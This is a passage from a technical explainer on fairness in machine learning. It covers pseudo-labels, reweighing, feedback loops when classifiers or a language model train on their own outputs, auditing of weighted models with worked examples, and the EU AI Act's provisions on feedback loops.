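where N is the total number of examples. The last term shrinks as unlabelled data are added, which is the benefit of using them. The first term is the cost of wrong pseudo-labels, and it is larger for groups the first model serves badly.

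In the running example, the first model's error rate is 12% for A's positives and 40% for B's. A comparison by group alone would miss this difference and suggest equal gains, because the model is 86% accurate in both groups. If 90% of the data were unlabelled, the first term of the upper limit would be about 11 points for A's positives and 36 for B's. These figures don't predict the actual error, but they show which people are most at risk.

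Zhu and colleagues measure the gain with a benefit ratio:

(accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy with the small labelled set) / (accuracy if every label were known − accuracy with the small labelled set).

A ratio of 25% means pseudo-labels produced a quarter of the improvement that complete labels would have. A negative ratio means they made the model worse for that group.

In tests of three semi-supervised methods on pictures and text, classes with higher accuracy at the start tended to have higher benefit ratios, even when every class had the same number of examples. In one test with ten kinds of object, five had 25 labelled pictures each and five had 12. Accuracy improved for cars and fell for dogs.

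The closest test to fairness reweighting used online comments that mentioned people of different races. The model classified each comment as toxic or non-toxic. Zhu and colleagues divided the comments into eight subgroups by race and true class, then balanced the subgroups by changing each one's sampling rate during training.

| Training data | Subgroups with lower accuracy | Lowest benefit ratio | Highest benefit ratio | Standard deviation (points) |
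|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | −13.8% | 29.5% | 19.3 |
| 400 labels, labelled data balanced | 2 of 8 | −11.3% | 33.9% | 17.3 |
| 400 labels, all data balanced | 1 of 8 | −7.4% | 40.6% | 15.3 |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 0 of 8 | 3.9% | 25.0% | 7.6 |

Without balancing, accuracy fell for harmless comments mentioning Black or Latino people, so the model wrongly flagged more of them as toxic. Balancing reduced the number of subgroups whose accuracy fell, but doubling the number of labels reduced the spread across subgroups far more. The subgroups' average benefit ratio rose only from about 12% to 15% over the four rows. Zhu and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary. Balancing the unlabelled comments also requires knowing which subgroup each belongs to.

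### Balancing by predicted class

Pseudo-balancing, from Dong and colleagues, does not require that knowledge because it balances the predictions. Their starting model recognised 98% of men but only 49% of women in a test set of 2,504 faces, most of them East Asian. They retrained it on unlabelled pictures from FairFace, a dataset with similar numbers of people from seven racial groups, and from smaller, less varied parts of it. In the table, a fixed threshold keeps predictions made with at least 90% confidence, and an adaptive threshold varies with how well the model seems to be learning each class.

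| Unlabelled pictures | Confidence threshold | Balanced? | Accuracy | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 73.3% | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| FairFace | Fixed | No | 75.7% | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| | | Yes | 79.8% | 82.4% | 77.3% |
| Black faces | Fixed | No | 71.4% | 99.1% | 43.7% |
| | | Yes | 74.4% | 96.7% | 52.1% |
| East Asian women | Fixed | No | 81.3% | 88.0% | 74.6% |
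| | | Yes | 71.6% | 90.3% | 44.1% |
| East Asian women | Adaptive | No | 56.0% | 76.1% | 36.0% |
| | | Yes | 71.9% | 83.4% | 60.3% |

(The accuracy of 71.6% doesn't match the figures for men and women beside it, which average 67.2%. It is a large fall either way.)

On the full FairFace dataset, balancing cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 43 points to 5, raising women's accuracy by 23 points and lowering men's by 15. Compared with the starting model, the gap fell by about nine-tenths, from 49 points to 5. Dong and colleagues report this as a 44.17% reduction in the gender gap, but that figure is actually the rise, in percentage points, of women's accuracy as a share of men's, from 49.63% to 93.80%.

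The method backfired on East Asian women with the fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues suggest that the starting model's weakness on East Asian faces made the pseudo-labels unreliable. A simpler explanation is the dataset's composition. If every picture shows a woman, every prediction of "man" is an error, and balancing makes these errors half of the training data. But this can't fully explain the result, since balancing helped on the same pictures with the adaptive threshold.

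These results apply only partly to lending or hiring. In these results, gender is both the predicted class and the group, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In the running example, sampling equal numbers of predicted positives and predicted negatives overall would leave A with 260 of every 360 positives. The practitioner would have to balance the predictions within each group.

Balancing within each group would also require the right target. About 53% of the people in FairFace are men, so an even split is close to the true proportion, and enforcing it corrects a model that predicts too few women. This resembles the digit experiment by Jiang and Nachum, who knew how often the correct label should occur. In group B, an even split would be far from the true base rate of 30%. If only 100 of B's members are predicted positive, balancing would keep all 100 and discard 300 of the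 400 predicted negatives, but it would not correct any of the 60 missed positives.

### Chains of classifiers

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed such a process for up to 40 generations. They trained an image generator on each original dataset to produce new pictures. The first classifier learned from pictures labelled by a separate model trained on the original labels. Every later classifier learned from new pictures labelled by the classifier before it. The generator stayed the same, so only the source of the labels changed.

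Two of the datasets contained handwritten digits or house numbers. The classifiers had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The researchers coloured the digits to create two groups, one more often in the favourable class than the other. Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10–15%, and the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds widened. On the house numbers, both gaps grew by about 20 points. Wyllie and colleagues point out that changes in the labels alone are enough to cause harm.

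The other two datasets contained faces. On FairFace, where the task was predicting gender, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within 10 generations, and the equalized-odds gap grew by about 20 points. On a dataset of celebrities rated as attractive or not, accuracy was close to chance from the start because the generator produced too many pictures from one class, a problem that has little to do with repeated labelling.

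Each classifier had nearly 100% accuracy and no equalized-odds gap when tested against its predecessor's labels. Each generation therefore added very few errors, but those errors accumulated over 40 generations.

#### Corrective sampling

Wyllie and colleagues also tried to correct the data at each step with a method called STAR. For each training batch, STAR draws about a quarter more pictures than it needs, or a third more when the pictures show house numbers. The previous classifier predicts each picture's class, and another model predicts its group. STAR then tries to fill the batch with equally many pictures from every combination of group and predicted class. If one combination has too few pictures, STAR fills the remaining places at random.

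This is close to reweighing with predictions as the counting label, the assigning label and the training target, except that it aims for equal cells. It reduced both fairness gaps on three of the four datasets, and accuracy on the handwritten digits also held up better. It did not improve fairness on FairFace, which Wyllie and colleagues attribute to the generator producing too few usable pictures of people who were not white. The first classifier was also only slightly better than guessing, so its predicted classes may have been too unreliable to balance.

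The success on three datasets is consistent with the argument that weights can't change a model that copies its targets, because these classifiers did not copy theirs exactly. Sampling can influence the errors that each new generation adds, but it can't restore what earlier generations lost. On the handwritten digits, the equalized-odds gap began to grow after generation 15, even as the demographic parity gap kept shrinking. Wyllie and colleagues explain that STAR was assigning favourable labels to equalize the groups, and that more of these labels disagreed with the original ones.

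Wyllie and colleagues then made half of each training set original data. Accuracy was much better, and STAR improved fairness only a little further. The gaps levelled off at around generation 25, much as we would expect from the simple loop with fresh labels. However, they sampled the original data to match the previous classifier's predicted rates for each group and class, so the labels were correct but their proportions still reflected the classifier's bias.

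Further experiments also replaced the generator, training each new one on pictures from the previous one. This usually caused damage faster. On the celebrity pictures, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated data, so weighting could not restore it because there were no examples left to weight.

### A language model trained on its own text

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a similar loop in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 professional biographies written by people, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography. In the few-shot version, it wrote a new biography after a prompt containing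 three real ones.

After each round, the model classified real biographies it had not trained on, choosing between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, Proskurina and colleagues measured the difference between how often it chose correctly for men and for women, then took the root mean square of these differences. The table shows this equal-opportunity gap in percentage points. For comparison, one model kept training on the real biographies.

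| Further rounds of training | Real biographies | Seeded | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 |

The comparison with real biographies suggests that repeated training alone doesn't widen the gap. In the seeded version, the gap rose by about six points, even though a person had written nearly half of the text in each biography. Some professions changed much more. After the initial training, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and after five more rounds the difference was 43 points.

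In the few-shot version, the gap rose and then returned almost to where it began. Accuracy at choosing the profession fell from 80% to 72%, so the model had not recovered. For attorneys, the gap between men and women went from 21 points to 44 and then to almost zero. This may be because the model came to favour one answer whatever the biography contained, which would treat men and women alike without being useful to either.

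Proskurina and colleagues also tried restarting from the original model in each round, so that bias could carry over only through the text. The gap was about 16 or 17 points after the first round and 18 or 19 after the last, so much of the increase came from the first exposure to generated text. The tables give one figure for each round, and some changes between rounds are as large as four points, so small differences may be due to chance.

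They argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. In the seeded version, the gap had already widened after one round, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had barely changed. After four further rounds, the MMLU score had dropped from 42 to 34 with seeded text and to 35 with real biographies, so the decline isn't specific to generated text. A practitioner who watched only MMLU would see almost the same decline in both models and miss the difference in fairness.

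The experiment did not test group weights. It balanced the classes by keeping the number of biographies equal across professions in every round, but the gap still grew. Bias could enter through the wording of the biographies and how often the model wrote about men or women in each profession.

### When decisions change the people in the data

In all the loops described so far, the model changes only the training data, so a practitioner can stop them by going back to the original labels. Decisions about real people can also change the facts being recorded, in which case the original labels may no longer describe the current population.

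*Fairness in AI* (2024) describes how a hiring system could create both kinds of loop. The company might reuse the system's biased recommendations as training data. Repeated rejections might also discourage women from applying, so even carefully checked labels would come from a different set of applicants.

| What the model changes | How it affects the next dataset |
|---|---|
| Training labels | Predictions replace recorded outcomes |
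| Training examples | Generated text or pictures replace real ones |
| Who is observed | Outcomes are recorded more often for some people than others |
| Who takes part | Members of a badly served group leave |
| How people behave | People change their features, their outcomes or both |

Suppose the 60 qualified members of B whom the first model rejected never apply again, while everyone else does. The next dataset has 90 positives among 440 members of B, so B's base rate falls from 30% to 20% even though every label is correct. Ordinary reweighing would raise the weight for B's positives from 1.33 to 1.77. That change is in the right direction, but the model can learn only from qualified members of B who resemble those it already accepts.

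In policing, a feedback loop can change who is observed. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) discusses the risk of training a model on arrests and using it to decide where to send police. If two districts have the same crime rate but police patrol one twice as often, they may make twice as many arrests there. The model would then send more patrols to that district, leading to more arrests. Researchers have proposed adjusting arrest counts for the amount of policing, which here would mean halving the count for the more heavily patrolled district. This works only if arrests rise in proportion to patrols. It was also unclear whether police forces trained such models on arrest data, because the models were generally proprietary. Selectively missing labels in lending and medicine raise the same difficulty.

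#### Parity by accepting everyone

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies retraining on pseudo-labels when people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. In its model, college applicants know the previous year's classifier and improve their features if acceptance is worth the effort. These improvements make them more likely to be qualified, as when a student prepares better for an exam. Each year, the college adds N applicants labelled by its classifier and K people labelled by experts to its data, then retrains the classifier.

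Applicants who improve will usually do just enough to pass the cut-off, where they may have only a moderate chance of being qualified. The classifier still labels all of them positive. Xie and Zhang illustrate this with a college whose training set has two qualified and two unqualified people. Four applicants improve enough for the classifier to accept them, but only three are qualified. The college adds all four as positives, along with one positive and one negative labelled by experts. The share of positives rises from 50% to 70%, and the next classifier is more lenient.

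The expected acceptance rate provably rises every year, and if there are few enough expert labels relative to predicted labels, the college eventually accepts everyone. The proof assumes that the classifier can learn the training data perfectly and that higher feature values always make someone more likely to be qualified. Meanwhile, the share of qualified applicants can fall from one year to the next, because a lower cut-off gives people less reason to improve.

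The theorem about fairness considers two groups with the same features and the same costs of improvement, where the experts underrate one group. The college uses a separate classifier for each group. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the classifiers label applicants with a cut-off, the underrated group has a lower acceptance rate until the college accepts everyone in both groups. Only then does it reach demographic parity.
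- If the college draws labels at random according to the scores, acceptance stops rising, but the gap between the groups remains. The classifiers keep learning the experts' bias.
- If the college uses a cut-off for the underrated group and random draws for the other, the gap closes and then reopens in the opposite direction.

The first outcome also satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, since true and false positive rates are 100% for every group. A practitioner who tracked only the gaps would see steady improvement as the classifier moved towards accepting everyone. In the simple loop, group B instead drifts towards very few acceptances, because its inherited labels lose more positives than they gain.

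Xie and Zhang simulated 15 rounds with 2,000 predicted labels and 100 expert labels per round, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The initial data came entirely from experts, but by the last round expert labels made up about a tenth of the training set. In one simulation, the experts overrated one group's chances of being qualified by 10 percentage points and underrated the other's by the same amount. Acceptance rates rose in both groups, as the theorem predicts, and simulations based on credit and income data showed similar patterns. With no new expert labels, the acceptance rate approached 100% after tens of rounds. When applicants did not respond to the classifier, the rates were much steadier, so the result should not be applied to pseudo-labels in general.

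For the third outcome, they suggest stopping the retraining when the gap is smallest, which was round 5 in one simulation. This requires treating the groups differently on purpose and knowing which group the experts underrate. It equalises acceptance rates only at that point, and by then the classifier may be accepting many unqualified people.

They also studied adjusting the cut-offs every round to enforce a fairness constraint, with labels drawn at random. Without the constraint, the disadvantaged group could sometimes overtake the other, because a stricter cut-off gave its members more reason to improve. When the college enforced demographic parity and applicants knew the cut-off accurately enough, the group always remained disadvantaged, meaning that it would still have had the lower acceptance rate if the college had removed the constraint.

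## Testing whether the weights correct or reinforce a disparity

A model that accepts everyone has no gap between groups, so a shrinking gap is not enough reason to approve a weighted model. An auditor also needs to know which labels produced the weights, how the model performs on people with independently checked outcomes, and how it would perform with other weights.

### What to write down first

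The auditor should ask for a short specification before seeing any results. This one would suit a lender that computes weights from predictions in a single step.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Positive class | Applicant repays the loan |
| Counting label | Unweighted model's predictions for people it did not train on |
| Assigning label | Recorded label |
| Training target | Recorded label |
| Fairness criterion | Equal opportunity, with a gap of at most 5 points |
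| Limit on accuracy | No more than 1 point below the unweighted model |

The first entry is needed because a positive prediction can be good or bad for the person receiving it, which changes who a false positive harms. Weights from simple prediction counts are meant to equalize acceptance rates, but the specification's criterion is equal true positive rates, which raises the question of whether the weights suit the criterion.

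The auditor can check which labels were used to compute the counts and which to assign the weights by adding up the weights by group and recorded label. In the running example, the weighted positive rates in A and B are both 40% for ordinary reweighing, 34% and 49% when the counts use predicted labels but the weights are assigned by recorded label, and 38.5% and 42% when both steps use predicted labels.

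### A test set outside the loop

The test labels should come from people who see neither the model's output nor the original decision. A second hiring panel could assess a random sample of applications, or a lender could approve a random sample of applicants and wait to see who repays. The sample has to include people the model would reject, because all the missed positives are among them. Nobody should use these labels to train the model, compute weights, choose settings or decide when to stop training. A separate validation set can be used for tuning.

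A language model could supply test labels cheaply, but a low error rate would not make them safe to use. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out that an error rate measures how many labels are wrong, not which ones. Suppose the labelling model misses 15 of B's 150 positives. If it misses them at random, the classifier's measured true positive rate stays at about 60%. If all 15 are among the 60 people the classifier missed, the measured rate rises to 90/135, or 67%. Two models trained on similar data could easily miss the same people.

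For each group, the results should include the rate of positive predictions, the true and false positive rates, and the number of people used to calculate each rate. The rates should be unweighted. In a test set the size of the running example, B's true positive rate of 60% would have a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, and the interval for the 28-point gap would run from about 19 to 37 points.

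Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than treating their results as two separate samples. Suppose a weighted model finds 20 of B's positives that the unweighted model missed, and misses 4 that the unweighted model found. B's true positive rate rises by 10.7 points, with a standard error of 3.1, whereas treating the results as separate samples would give a standard error of 5.5. Group rates alone don't show how many people the two models classified differently, so the auditor should ask for individual predictions as well.

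### Five models to compare

Published comparisons often change several things at once. To separate the effects of each choice, the practitioner can train five models that differ in one respect at a time.

| Weights | Counting label | Assigning label | Compare with | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary reweighing | Recorded | Recorded | No weights | Reweighing itself |
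| One step, assigned by record | Predicted | Recorded | Ordinary reweighing | Counting label |
| One step, assigned by prediction | Predicted | Predicted | One step, assigned by record | Assigning label |
| Adaptive | Predicted, updated each round | Recorded | One step, assigned by record | Repeated updates |

All five use the same type of model, the same data splits and seeds, and recorded labels as training targets. The one-step weights should come from the unweighted model's predictions, with no damping constant or cap, and the adaptive version should start with no preference for examples near the cut-off. The practitioner can then add these features one at a time. If the finished system will train on pseudo-labels, the practitioner also needs a comparison in which only the training target changes.

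Changing the label used to count the weights also changes their strength. In log-odds, ordinary reweighing raises B relative to A by 0.85, while weights counted on predictions raise it by 1.47. Raising each ordinary weight to the power 1.73 gives the same 1.47 shift without using predictions. If a sixth model trained with these stronger weights does as well as the one with prediction-based weights, the predictions helped only by making the correction stronger. With two groups and a logistic regression that includes group as an input, the two models should be almost identical.

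Results also vary between runs. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared reweighing with four alternatives, including no mitigation, on prediction tasks from US survey data. Two complete audits with different seeds recommended different methods in 53.8% of comparisons, while hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed the recommendation in only 37.3%. Without the seed comparison, an auditor might have attributed those changes to the missing labels. The 53.8% reflects differences in sampling as well as randomness in training, because a new seed also changed which people were sampled.

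The simplest safeguard is to rerun the unweighted model with several seeds and measure how much its gap varies. If the difference between two weighting methods is no larger than that variation, it could be due to chance. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) also varied batch size, learning rate and model architecture, and argues that comparing methods at one standard setting can hide differences between them. Each of the five models should therefore get the same amount of tuning.

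### Reading the results

The next table gives invented results for a test set with the same people as the running example, where the criterion is equal opportunity.

| Result | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Predicted positive, A | Predicted positive, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 88% | 60% | 16% | 3% | 52% | 20% |
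| Correction | 86% | 82% | 12% | 8% | 49% | 30% |
| Overshoot | 70% | 94% | 6% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Cosmetic change | 64% | 62% | 8% | 25% | 36% | 36% |
| Reinforcement | 90% | 52% | 18% | 2% | 54% | 17% |

In the correction, the model finds 33 more of B's positives and 5 fewer of A's. It also wrongly flags 18 more people in B, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false positive does. In the overshoot, the gap is almost as large as before but now favours B, so weaker weights would probably work better.

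The cosmetic change has the best fairness figures in the table, with equal acceptance rates and true positive rates that differ by only 2 points. But the model finds 60 fewer of A's positives than it did without weights, and only 3 more of B's. The auditor can catch this by comparing each group's results with and without the weights.

Weights assigned by prediction can produce another kind of cosmetic change. They make the training data look nearly equal, but they cancel in a flexible model, so the new model makes much the same predictions as the unweighted one. If B's true positive rate falls below its unweighted level, the weights have reinforced the disparity. If the two ways of assigning weights give identical results, the auditor should check that the predictions were made for people outside the training data, because a model that has memorised its training labels makes the two methods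 the same.

Calculating the rates separately against the recorded labels and the independent ones is also useful. If the gap narrows on the recorded labels but widens on the independent ones, the weights are probably reinforcing an error in the records.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a case in which fairness improved only cosmetically. They used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of adjusting a model's outputs after training. The model predicted which students would succeed, so a false positive was a struggling student whom advisers would not contact. One method narrowed the gap between women and men in true positive rates from 3.5 points to 0.3, and also narrowed the gaps in false positive rates and positive predictions. But the share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to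 73% among men.

Two of the six methods helped the wrong group because the researchers' versions treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of these methods lowered the domestic rate to 71% and slightly raised the international rate. An auditor of group weights can similarly check which group's positives received the larger weight, and why.

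Tomar found that adjusting cut-offs to equalize error rates mostly made the model worse for everyone. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. The specification's 1-point limit on accuracy loss comes from this audit. Adjusted cut-offs stayed within that limit in only 1.7% of the cases where they narrowed a gap.

### Checks on the weights

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) describes the effective sample size as a measure of how many examples a weighted regression meaningfully uses:

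effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

With equal weights, this is just the number of examples. For ordinary reweighing in the running example, the weights sum to 1,000, and the sum of their squares is

250 × 0.80² + 250 × 1.20² + 150 × 1.33² + 350 × 0.86² = 1,044.

The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,044, or 958, so the weights cost about 4% of the data.

| Weights, all assigned by recorded label | Σw | Σw² | Effective sample size |
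|---|---|---|---|
| Counted on recorded labels | 1,000 | 1,044 | 958 |
| Counted on predictions | 1,056 | 1,274 | 876 |
| Counted on predictions, with only 2 predicted positives in B | 10,595 | 644,384 | 174 |
| The same, with weights capped at 5 | 1,520 | 4,597 | 502 |

In the third row, B's 150 recorded positives each have a weight of 65.5, and the other 850 people add very little to the effective sample size. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, reports the same loss as a design effect, the actual sample size divided by the effective one. The design effect here is 5.7.

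Capping the weights recovers much of the effective sample size, but the capped weights no longer match the formula. The auditor should see results with the cap halved and doubled to check whether the conclusion depends on it. A cap cannot help with an empty cell. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) notes that survey weighting cannot correct for a category with nobody in it.

The overall effective sample size can also look healthy when one cell is very small. In Kamiran and Calders' example of ten job applicants, it is 8.3, but a single man represents all rejected men. The auditor should also check the number of people in each cell. When weights vary within a cell, as they do in methods that favour examples near the cut-off, the auditor can apply the formula to each cell separately. These checks measure only how much data the weights leave to learn from, not whether the weights are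 right.

Small groups cause the same problem in the test set. McConvey and colleagues had 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that included non-binary students. The published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded. One method raised this group's true positive rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student. Tomar leaves out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. That minimum is low, since 25 members of B would include only seven or eight positives. An auditor should still list the groups that are too small to assess, along with their sizes.

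### Oscillation and when to stop

For adaptive weights, the practitioner should save the weights and the signed gap on validation data after every round. Gaps of 12, −11, 12 and −11 points mean that the advantage is switching between groups and the updates should be smaller, but without the signs the gap would look stable. If the weights keep growing while the gap stays the same, the model is not responding to them, and more rounds will not help.

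A stopping rule might require a validation gap of no more than 5 points for three rounds in a row, with accuracy within the limit, and allow 20 rounds at most. The tolerance should not be much smaller than the standard error of the gap. With a validation set the size of the running example, the standard error of the gap in true positive rates is about 4.5 points, so a 1-point tolerance would mostly select rounds where the measured gap was small by chance. The practitioner uses the test set once, after choosing the final round, because gaps that nearly vanish in training can reappear on new people.

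### When groups differ in base rate

Unequal error rates do not always mean that a model has learned badly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups themselves differ. (A disaggregated evaluation is one that reports results separately for each group.)

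Suppose that in both groups, 80% of people with high test scores are positive and 20% of people with low scores are. Group A has 250 high scorers and 250 low scorers. Group B, now with 600 members, has 100 high scorers and 500 low scorers. The base rates are therefore 50% in A and 30% in B. If the test score is the only feature, the most accurate model accepts all the high scorers and rejects all the low scorers, which classifies 80% of each group correctly. Its true positive rate is 80% in A but only 44% in B, because more than half of B's positives have low scores. Weights could narrow this gap, but only by treating people with the same score differently or by making the model less accurate.

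To detect such cases, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole test population so that its features match those of one group, then compare the weighted results with that group's actual results. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their features belongs to the group. In the example, the weighted population would have the same mix of scores as B and a true positive rate of 44%, which matches B's actual rate, so the difference in test scores explains the gap.

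Groups with different base rates can still have equal error rates. If positives have similar features in both groups, and so do negatives, a model that doesn't use group as an input has the same true and false positive rates in each group. Adding group as an input can make these rates unequal. In many other cases, neither the features nor the labels alone explain the difference in error rates.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Features explained more of the difference between groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between the features and enrolment differed between groups.

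The method can also miss a bad model. If the model in the example accepted only low scorers, its true positive rates would be 20% in A and 56% in B. The difference in test scores would explain that gap too, because any model that ignores group treats people with the same score alike. So the auditor still has to check accuracy and ask why the scores differ. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate predictions serve the fairness goal and that the data represent the population without bias.

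### When only some outcomes are known

That last assumption fails when a lender has repayment records only for approved applicants. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model for the recorded people is also best for everyone if selection into the records depends only on features the model uses. If selection depends on the outcome together with group or features, a model can look well calibrated for every group in the records but be miscalibrated in the full population. Evaluators cannot tell from the test data alone which case applies.

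Valdrighi and colleagues note that demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, so the lender can measure it directly from its decisions. The true positive rate is much harder to measure because it depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. For the lender that approved only 100 members of B, 90 of whom repaid, the rate for B could be anywhere from 18%, if all 400 rejected members would have repaid, to 100%, if none would.

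A small random sample of rejected people narrows this range considerably. Suppose the lender approves 100 of the 400 at random and 15 repay. The estimate is then 60 missed positives and a true positive rate of 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 51% to 74%. An auditor with a limited budget is likely to learn more from labels for rejected people than from additional labels for approved ones.

### Records for repeated retraining

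Approval of one model does not cover the models later trained on its outputs. The developer should keep a record for each generation and decide in advance when to return to an earlier version. The limits below are examples, and the right ones depend on the application.

| What to record, by group | Example of a rollback condition |
|---|---|
| Share of training labels made by a model, and their share of the total weight | More than half the weight in any group |
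| True and false positive rates against fresh labels | 5 points worse than in the approved version |
| People in each cell of group and class | Fewer than 50 in any cell |
| Number of people applying | A fall of one-fifth in one group only |

Overall agreement with fresh labels is not enough, because it was 86% in both groups even for the original model. The test should also compare each generation with the version the auditor approved. If group B's true positive rate falls by 2 points per generation, it will be 20 points lower after ten generations without ever triggering a 5-point limit on the drop from one generation to the next.

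Applying the limit requires enough fresh labels to estimate the true positive rate precisely. With labels for 200 randomly chosen members of B, about 60 would be positive, and the estimated true positive rate would have a standard error of 6.3 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would require labels for about 1,280 people. A developer who cannot label that many people in each generation could combine labels from several generations, but would then notice problems later.

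Rolling back the model also means removing the labels it made, because otherwise the next version will learn from them. Removing them is only possible if each label is tagged with the model or person that produced it.

### The EU requirement on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design these systems to eliminate or minimize the risk that biased outputs feed back into the data the system later uses. They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

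The article sets no numerical limit and prescribes no test. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it offline and releases each version separately, so a cautious developer would assume it does.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the wording of Article 15 but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

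The same regulation added Article 4a, which already applies and lets developers process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Developers who want to compare generations over several years should therefore calculate each generation's group totals before deleting the data.
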